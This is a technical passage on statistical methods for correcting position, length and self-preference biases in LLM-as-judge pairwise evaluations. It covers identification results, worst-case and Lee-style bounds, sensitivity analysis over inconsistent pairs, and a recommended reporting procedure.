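Including position in the statistical model reduced its prediction error on unseen questions by 14% to 23% across four datasets. It also changed some rankings. On three of the datasets, the three least sensitive judges were no longer the same set, so a developer who drops insensitive judges would have dropped a different set. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. On MT-Bench, the statistical model ranked Claude-v1 above GPT-4 without position and below it with position, which matches the ranking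 from 1,689 human votes. Only six language models were ranked and the other four kept their places, so the closer match with human votes comes from a single swap.

Keeping all the verdicts does not make the estimates reliable if the model is wrong. In simulations with position, length and family effects, the 95% intervals from a model that omitted all three contained the true win probability 55.3% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36.3% with 10,000. *OSCAR*'s intervals contained it about 95% of the time throughout, but the simulated data followed *OSCAR*'s equation for the average verdict.

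### Single-order data, human labels and ties

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) establishes exactly when the position effect can be estimated, which does not always require swap pairs. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and A with C many times, always seeing the first-named answer first. The log-odds of choosing the first-shown answer are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.7. The first two add up to 2.7, which is the difference in score between A and C plus two position effects. The third is the same difference plus one position effect, so the position effect is 1.0.

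The method fails if the order of the answers always lines up with what the analyst is comparing. For example, if a new system's answer always comes first and a baseline's always second, the analyst can't distinguish a preference for the first slot from a higher score for every new system. If the order varies enough, an analyst can correct for position even in old datasets that never used swaps, where a consistency filter is impossible.

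Cai and colleagues also show why averaged verdicts do not fit a single set of scores. If the position effect is 2 and each of three answers is 1 point better than the next, averaging both orders gives log-odds of 0.45 between neighbors and 1.05 between the best and the worst. A Bradley–Terry model requires the latter to be 0.90, the sum of the two gaps between neighbors. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate each judge's scores and position effect from the original verdicts, then combine the scores.

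*DIAL* then uses a small number of human comparisons to bring the combined scores closer to human preferences. This can address some errors that no treatment of display order can fix. In the simplest version, the human labels can only stretch or shrink the gaps in the judges' consensus ranking, or reverse the whole order. If all the judges favor long answers, the ranking will still reflect that. In an adaptive version, the human labels can also change the ranking.

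The team collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, in both orders. When they restricted the data so that only 5% of comparisons had swapped orders, a model that doesn't account for position predicted much worse, while *DIAL*'s predictions stayed stable. With only 2,000 judge verdicts on Chatbot Arena, the adaptive version kept improving as human labels were added, while the anchored version hardly improved.

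*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models each pair of answers individually. Each pair has a preference, which stays the same when the answers swap places, and a tendency to be a tie. The model adds the judge's position effect to the preference in one order and subtracts it in the other. It then gives the probabilities that A is better, that B is better and that the two tie, so a pair with contradictory verdicts stays in the data with an uncertain result.

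The paper proves that forced-choice verdicts, which allow no tie option, cannot show how many pairs are really ties. A 60–40 split is consistent with no ties, but also with half the pairs being ties and the rest dividing 30 to 20. This adds to the doubts about recoding an inconsistent pair as a tie, since the verdicts can't show whether it is one.

*BayesJudge* also estimates how each human rater tends to err. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, its uncertainty about a pair was moderately correlated with disagreement among the raters (0.40). Human labels combined with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts predicted an expert's held-out label 65.3% of the time, compared with 43.7% for human labels alone. But adding the verdicts lowered accuracy for crowdworkers' labels from 68.9% to 42.3%, so the recovered "preference" depends on whose judgments dominate the model. Zhang and colleagues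 include no length term in the main model, so a judge's bias toward long answers would appear as a preference for those answers.

### Why complete data still do not identify a length bias

Adding a length term does not necessarily solve this. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from a judge's taste for a fixed feature of that answer. Their July 2026 paper uses a model in which the log-odds that the first answer, *a*, beats *b* are:

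θ<sub>*a*</sub> − θ<sub>*b*</sub> + *c*(*x<sub>a</sub>* − *x<sub>b</sub>*) + κ

Each answer has its own quality θ and a feature *x*, here 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The judge's preference for elaboration is *c*, and its position effect is κ. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from *c* has no net effect on any comparison.

For example, an elaborate answer might be no better than a terse one but get a boost of 1 from the judge's preference for elaboration, or it might be better by 1 and get no such boost. Without a position effect, the elaborate answer wins 73.1% of the time in both cases, so the win rate can't separate quality from the judge's preference. The position effect can be separated from quality because the same answer can appear in either slot without becoming more or less elaborate.

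A consistency filter can't distinguish the two explanations either. If every verdict has the same probability under both and the errors behave alike, the retention rate and the filtered win rate are also the same under both. The running example avoided this problem only because the longer answers were assumed to be no better than the shorter ones.

Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 pools of answers. They varied *c*, refitted the other parameters each time, and measured how much the fit worsened. It never worsened, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the check mainly shows that collecting more data of the same kind does not help estimate *c*.

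Software will still report a value for *c* if the analyst supplies a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. The usual prior treats quality and elaboration as unrelated, so the model counts any part of an answer's success that correlates with elaboration as bias. Xu and colleagues built pools of 30 answers in which quality and elaboration were unrelated and measured how many of the five best each method found. For five biased but competent judges, the share was 61% without a correction, 61% after a majority vote over both orders, and 85% with the length correction. On SummEval, where people also rated longer summaries more highly, the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to make results worse once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22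 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

*OSCAR* can estimate a length effect because it assigns scores to models, and one model writes answers of many lengths. But this relies on a similar assumption, that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. Self-preference can be even harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues show that if all judges and competitors come from two families, a difference in quality can be exactly canceled by bias. The verdicts are the same whether the families are equally good and the judges unbiased, or one family is better and the judges from both favor the other. Adding a judge from a third family resolves the ambiguity, provided that it has no family preference of its own.

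### Designs that supply the missing information

Xu and colleagues propose writing a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and having the statistical model assign both the same quality. When a judge compares the two versions, quality cancels, leaving only the judge's preference for elaboration and the position effect. Showing the pair in both orders separates these two effects. In their test with 15 answers in two versions each, four judges and 20,880 verdicts, the design made *c* estimable in all 24 pools. In a larger test, the evidence about *c* grew with the size of the pool, but without the pairing it stayed at zero.

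The estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that both versions are equally good. The team used elaborations that added no content, so the result may not apply to longer answers that explain more. Padding experiments such as those of Zheng and colleagues rely on the same assumption. They would also benefit from keeping every verdict, because a consistency filter would still inflate the measured preference for the padded version.

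If an evaluator can't rewrite the answers, the paper suggests a check using a small set of trusted labels from people or a stronger judge. The evaluator applies the length correction only if the corrected model agrees with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With five labels, the check wrongly approved the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more, it never did. However, the trials came from only 60 pools, so wrong approvals could still occur in as many as 6% of pools.

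The check is much less reliable at approving corrections that would help. It approved them 22% of the time with five labels and 59% of the time with 40. Getting 40 labels from a strong judge cost about ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation.

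## Sensitivity analyses for an evaluation pipeline

An analyst who has only the four outcome counts can still show how much a result depends on the inconsistent pairs. Let π be the share of those pairs in which the judge's latent preference is for the longer answer. In the running example, the judge picks the longer answer twice in 309 of 1,000 pairs and is inconsistent on 578, so the overall latent preference for the longer answer is:

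0.309 + 0.578π

Raising π by 0.1 raises this rate by 5.8 points. The table expresses the earlier assumptions about these pairs as values of π and adds two more, 0.33 and 0.54:

| π | Assumption about the inconsistent pairs | Overall preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All favor the shorter answer | 30.9% |
| 0.33 | Just enough favor the shorter answer to cancel the bias | 50.0% |
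| 0.50 | They split evenly, as tie recoding implies | 59.8% |
| 0.54 | They split as the model that separates length from position predicts | 62.3% |
| 0.73 | They split as the consistent pairs do, as the filter implies | 73.2% |
| 1 | All favor the longer answer | 88.7% |

The first and last rows are worst-case bounds, a method that goes back to Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). The econometrics blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains that the method replaces an unobservable quantity with its lowest possible value and then with its highest. Yasenov calls such bounds sharp if every value between them could be the true one, given the data and the assumptions. The bounds here are sharp because every value between them corresponds to some π between 0 and 1. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not narrow them.

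The distance between the bounds equals the share of inconsistent pairs, here 57.8 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) derives a similar interval for judges that grade AI agents. Its width equals the share of cases for which the calibration data do not establish the judge's error rates.

The lower bound is also the filtered win rate multiplied by the retention rate, *R*. A filtered win rate of 73.2% therefore guarantees a latent preference for longer answers only if *R* is above 68.3%. At 75% retention, the bounds would be 54.9% and 79.9%, so the direction of the bias would no longer depend on π.

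### Which values of π are plausible

For the bias to vanish, the judge would have to prefer the shorter answer in two thirds of the inconsistent pairs, even though it picked the longer one in 73% of the consistent pairs. This is unlikely under a simple model in which the judge's preferences are normally distributed and the position effect is the same for every pair. In that model, π, the share of inconsistent pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer, lies between 0.5 and the filtered win rate. Fitting the model to the consistent pairs, 309 favoring the longer answer and 113 the shorter, gives a π of 0.57 and an overall preference for the longer answer of 64%.

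The model fails if length affects close and clear-cut pairs differently. Suppose a judge strongly favors the longer answer when it contains more information but slightly favors the shorter one when both say the same thing. The judge would then mostly favor longer answers in the consistent pairs and shorter answers in the inconsistent ones, so π could be below 0.33. An analyst who suspects this should collect more evidence on the inconsistent pairs.

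### What repeated calls can reveal

Two verdicts are often too few to reveal a weak preference. Suppose the judge sees an inconsistent pair 50 more times in each order. It picks the longer answer 45 times when that answer comes first and 15 times when it comes second, or 60% of the time overall. If being first helps both answers equally in log-odds, a rate above 50% points to a latent preference for the longer answer. If a judge reports the probability of each verdict, one call in each order can provide the same information.

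Repeating a request adds no information about a pair if the judge picks the same slot every time. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested a model on comparisons from political science, repeated 493 identical requests and got the same winner in 98.6% of them. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Most of those reversals would probably recur if the researchers repeated the requests.

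Unresolved pairs limit how far repeated calls can narrow the range. Suppose an analyst retests a random 100 of the 578 inconsistent pairs. The judge leans toward the longer answer in 45 and the shorter in 25, and always picks the same slot in the other 30. Depending on how those 30 are counted, π is between 0.45 and 0.75, which puts the overall preference between 56.9% and 74.3%. Sampling error could lower the bottom of this range to about 52%, still above the level that would indicate no bias.

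In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, it took 11 calls for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50, and 15 calls on the least stable questions. At 11 calls in each order, retesting 100 pairs would take 2,200 calls, slightly more than the 2,000 in the original evaluation. Inconsistent pairs may well need more than 11, since they probably include many of the least stable ones.

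Repeated calls to the judge must cover both presentation orders. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, found that its judge's verdicts matched in 83% to 87% of cases across repeated runs in one order. But human-edited videos won 55.6% of comparisons when they came first and 20.2% when they came second. The main results average the two orders. To compare the judge with people, however, the study always showed the human edit first and took the majority of three calls. This majority vote reduces random variation but does not remove the position effect.

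An analyst can also use the inconsistency rate to check for a position effect before making more calls. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, consider a judge that has a stable preference and expresses it with probability *p*, independently in each order. It contradicts itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 50%. The rate of 57.8% in the running example therefore can't come from this kind of noise alone. In their study, Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8% of pairs and Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, so position must have affected both. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 reversed on less than half, which is compatible with noise, a position effect or both.

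### What human labels can reveal

Human labels do not measure π directly, because they record which answer people think is better rather than which one the judge would pick if order had no effect. They narrow the range of possible values for π only if the analyst also makes an assumption about how well the judge's latent preferences match human ones.

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in half of the inconsistent pairs, and the analyst assumes that the judge's latent preference agrees with theirs at least 70% of the time, both when they prefer the longer answer and when they prefer the shorter one. Then π, the share of inconsistent pairs in which the judge latently prefers the longer answer, is between 0.35 and 0.65. It is lowest if the judge agrees on 70% of the pairs in which people prefer the longer answer and on all of the others, and highest if the judge agrees on all of the pairs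 in which people prefer the longer answer and on 70% of the others. Across all pairs, the judge then prefers the longer answer between 51.1% and 68.5% of the time.

This conclusion is fragile. If the minimum agreement were 60% instead of 70%, the lower limit would fall to 48.2%. If the human labels covered only a random 100 of the 578 pairs, their margin of error would be about nine points, and the lower limit would fall to about 47.5% even with 70% agreement. An analyst could measure agreement on the consistent pairs, but agreement may be lower on the inconsistent ones.

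*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) also uses outside calibration to bound a model's error rates, then uses those bounds to calculate a range for how common a label is. It explains that adding more judges is a poor substitute for calibration because methods that infer the truth from several raters usually need the raters' errors to be independent given the true label. Without that assumption, the ratings are consistent with a range of answers.

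Human labels are more useful for checking quality, including the running example's assumption that longer answers are no better than shorter ones. The labels should come from random samples of both consistent and inconsistent pairs. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60% of the consistent pairs and 40% of the inconsistent ones, which came to 48% of all pairs. Length would then be nearly unrelated to quality in the full data but clearly associated with it in the filtered data, and some of the judge's 73.2% preference for longer answers would reflect quality. Labelers should see the answers in random order so that their own position effects do not favor longer or shorter answers.

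### Bounds on the difference between two conditions

Some studies measure how an intervention changes a bias, such as whether a new prompt makes a judge favor long answers more. If the prompt also changes which pairs are consistent, the filtered results with and without it come from different sets of pairs.

David Lee's *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009) develops bounds for a similar problem. A randomized study of Job Corps, a US training program, measured the program's effect on wages. As in Heckman's example, wages were missing for people without jobs, and the program could affect who had one. Four years after the study began, the worst-case bounds on the effect ran from −0.75 to 0.80 in log wages, too wide to show whether the program raised or lowered wages. Lee narrowed them by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the program could move some people into employment or some out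 of it, but not both.

Under this assumption, the group with more observed outcomes consists of people who would be observed under either condition, plus some who are observed only because of the condition they were assigned. Lee's method calculates how many extra people there are, then estimates the effect twice, once without that many of the highest outcomes and once without that many of the lowest. The two estimates bound the effect on people who would be observed under either condition.

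To apply the method to a judge, suppose each of two prompts runs on its own random set of 1,000 pairs:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer picked twice | 300 | 400 |
| Shorter answer picked twice | 200 | 225 |
| Inconsistent | 500 | 375 |
| Filtered win rate for the longer answer | 60% | 64% |

The new prompt retains 125 more pairs than the old one, or 20% of its 625. If those extra pairs all favored the shorter answer, removing them would leave 400 wins for the longer answer in 500 pairs, or 80%. If they all favored the longer answer, 275 wins would remain, or 55%. The new prompt therefore changes the preference for longer answers by between −5 and +20 points, so the preference could have decreased even though the filtered win rate rose by 4 points.

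These bounds are much narrower than the worst-case bounds on latent preference across all pairs, which are −40 and +47.5 points. But they apply only to pairs on which the judge is consistent under both prompts, so they don't measure how the prompt affects the other pairs.

The trimmed share depends on the difference between the two retention rates, not on how much data is missing. In week 90 of the Job Corps study, about 54% of people had no recorded wage, yet Lee's bounds on the effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. If two prompts retain equal shares of pairs, nothing is trimmed, and comparing the filtered rates directly is valid under monotonicity.

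Monotonicity is plausible if a new prompt weakens the position effect on every pair and changes nothing else. It is much less plausible if the condition is length itself. In the earlier set of ten pairs, the filter retained four pairs both before and after length added 1.5 to every lean, but not the same four. The pair with a lean of −4 dropped out, and one with a lean of 2 replaced it. Because the number retained did not change, Lee's method would trim nothing, and its estimate of the effect of length would be the full rise in the filtered win rate, from 50% to 75%, even though length changed no latent preferences in the three pairs retained both times.

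Lee could not test monotonicity directly because each person was in only one condition. As a partial check when retention is equal across conditions, Lee suggests comparing the recorded characteristics of the retained groups. A difference suggests that the condition caused some people to be retained and others to be lost.

A judge can compare the same pairs under both prompts, so an analyst can count the pairs retained only under the old prompt and compare the prompts directly on the pairs retained under both, without bounds. Lee's method is therefore most useful when the prompts ran on different pairs, as might happen if a company tested each on separate user traffic.

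Lee also describes a result by Zhang and Rubin that gives bounds without assuming monotonicity if the two retention rates add up to more than 100%. At rates of 90% and 95%, at least 85% of pairs must be consistent under both prompts. In the example, the guaranteed overlap is only 12.5%, too small to give useful bounds.

### A comparison of tie codings on human votes

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee (2026) tested how the treatment of ties affects comparisons based on human votes. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and can call a tie. For each pair of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the analysis measured the margin, which is the distance between one model's win rate and 50%.

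Ties were more common in close comparisons. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs of models, but 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 10 points or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of the data from the comparisons that are hardest to settle.

Lee then calculated margins under three codings and reported the 10th percentile, the margin that only the closest tenth of comparisons fall below:

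| Treatment of ties | 10th-percentile margin |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 13.3 points |
| Count half a vote for each model | 10.5 points |
| Count them against the first-listed model | 9.3 points |

Lee concludes that dropping ties gives an optimistic picture. The direction is expected, because counting ties as half-votes shrinks the margin of any one comparison by its tie rate. The size is less certain, since the same percentile is 8.2 points in the paper's main results with ties dropped. The third coding, which Lee calls pessimistic, is only one end of a worst-case analysis, because counting ties against the first-listed model reduces its lead if it is ahead but increases the other model's lead if it is behind.

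The paper also infers that counting ties as half-votes increases the number of judgments needed to detect a difference. That inference scales the number by the inverse square of the margin, which assumes that half-votes vary as much as full votes. They vary less, and allowing for this gives the same total number of comparisons whether ties are counted as half-votes or dropped, even though dropping them makes the difference look larger.

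Human ties are only an analogy for inconsistent pairs, since a judge can be inconsistent without seeing the answers as equal. The study's clearest lesson for judges is that the discarded cases are spread unevenly across comparisons, so a single overall correction will not suit every comparison.

### Undoing a published filter

If a paper reports only a filtered win rate and *R*, a reader can multiply the excess by *R* to recover the swap-averaged excess under forced choice. The same two figures give the worst-case bounds. Multiplying 73.2% by 0.422 gives the lower bound of 30.9%, and adding the inconsistent 57.8% gives the upper bound of 88.7%.

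If a paper omits *R* but reports how often the judge picked the first slot, that rate sets an upper bound on *R*. A judge that picks the first slot 72% of the time can be consistent on at most 56% of pairs, so a filtered win rate of 73.2% implies a swap-averaged rate of at most 63%.

Readers comparing judges need each judge's retention rate. Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges from four model families support answers from their own family more than the other judges do. Across 4,656 swap pairs, the average difference was 6.7 points when each reversed pair counted as half a win, and 21.1 points among consistent pairs only. They reject the larger figure as a corrected estimate because consistency depends on the verdicts and Qwen contributes many more consistent pairs than Gemma.

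The two orders agreed 44.6% of the time overall. Multiplying the 21.1-point difference among consistent pairs by that rate gives 9.4 points, about 40% more than the actual 6.7. Using each judge's own rate helps only a little. If the filter had kept the same share of a judge's pairs for every family's answers, the consistent pairs would show a difference of about 16 points, not 21.1. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the share kept depending on whose answers the judge was comparing, or from occasional ties. A reader would need the counts for every combination of judge and answer family to undo the filter properly.

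### A reporting procedure

1. Choose the target (behavior, latent preference or accuracy) before looking at the results. If some choices come later, say which. *JudgeSense* fixed its main measure before the full run but set several thresholds after the first judge's results were in, and it identifies them.

2. Publish the number of pairs in each of the four outcomes, separately for every judge, prompt and category in the comparison. If the judge can answer "Equal", publish all nine combinations. Report refusals and unreadable replies separately. *JudgeSense* also repeats its comparisons between judges on the items that all of them answered, and again with every refusal counted as a disagreement. It is also useful to release the inconsistent pairs themselves, as *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, does with the comparisons that depend on order.

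3. Report the filtered win rate, the swap-averaged win rate and *R* together. Calculate uncertainty by resampling pairs, because the two verdicts in a pair are not independent. In the running example, the standard error of the swap-averaged rate is 0.98 points, while treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent would give 1.10. At 90% retention and the same win rate, the correct figure would be 1.47, so the shortcut would make the result look too precise.

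4. If the target is latent preference, give the worst-case bounds, the value of π at which the conclusion changes, and the range of π that seems plausible, with reasons. If possible, retest a random sample of inconsistent pairs in both orders.

5. State which conclusions change with the treatment of inconsistent pairs. In the running example, the judge favors longer answers for any π above 0.33, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on the treatment. Awuni and colleagues ran 72 versions of their analysis, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. Every version showed a preference for the judge's own family, but the estimates ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.
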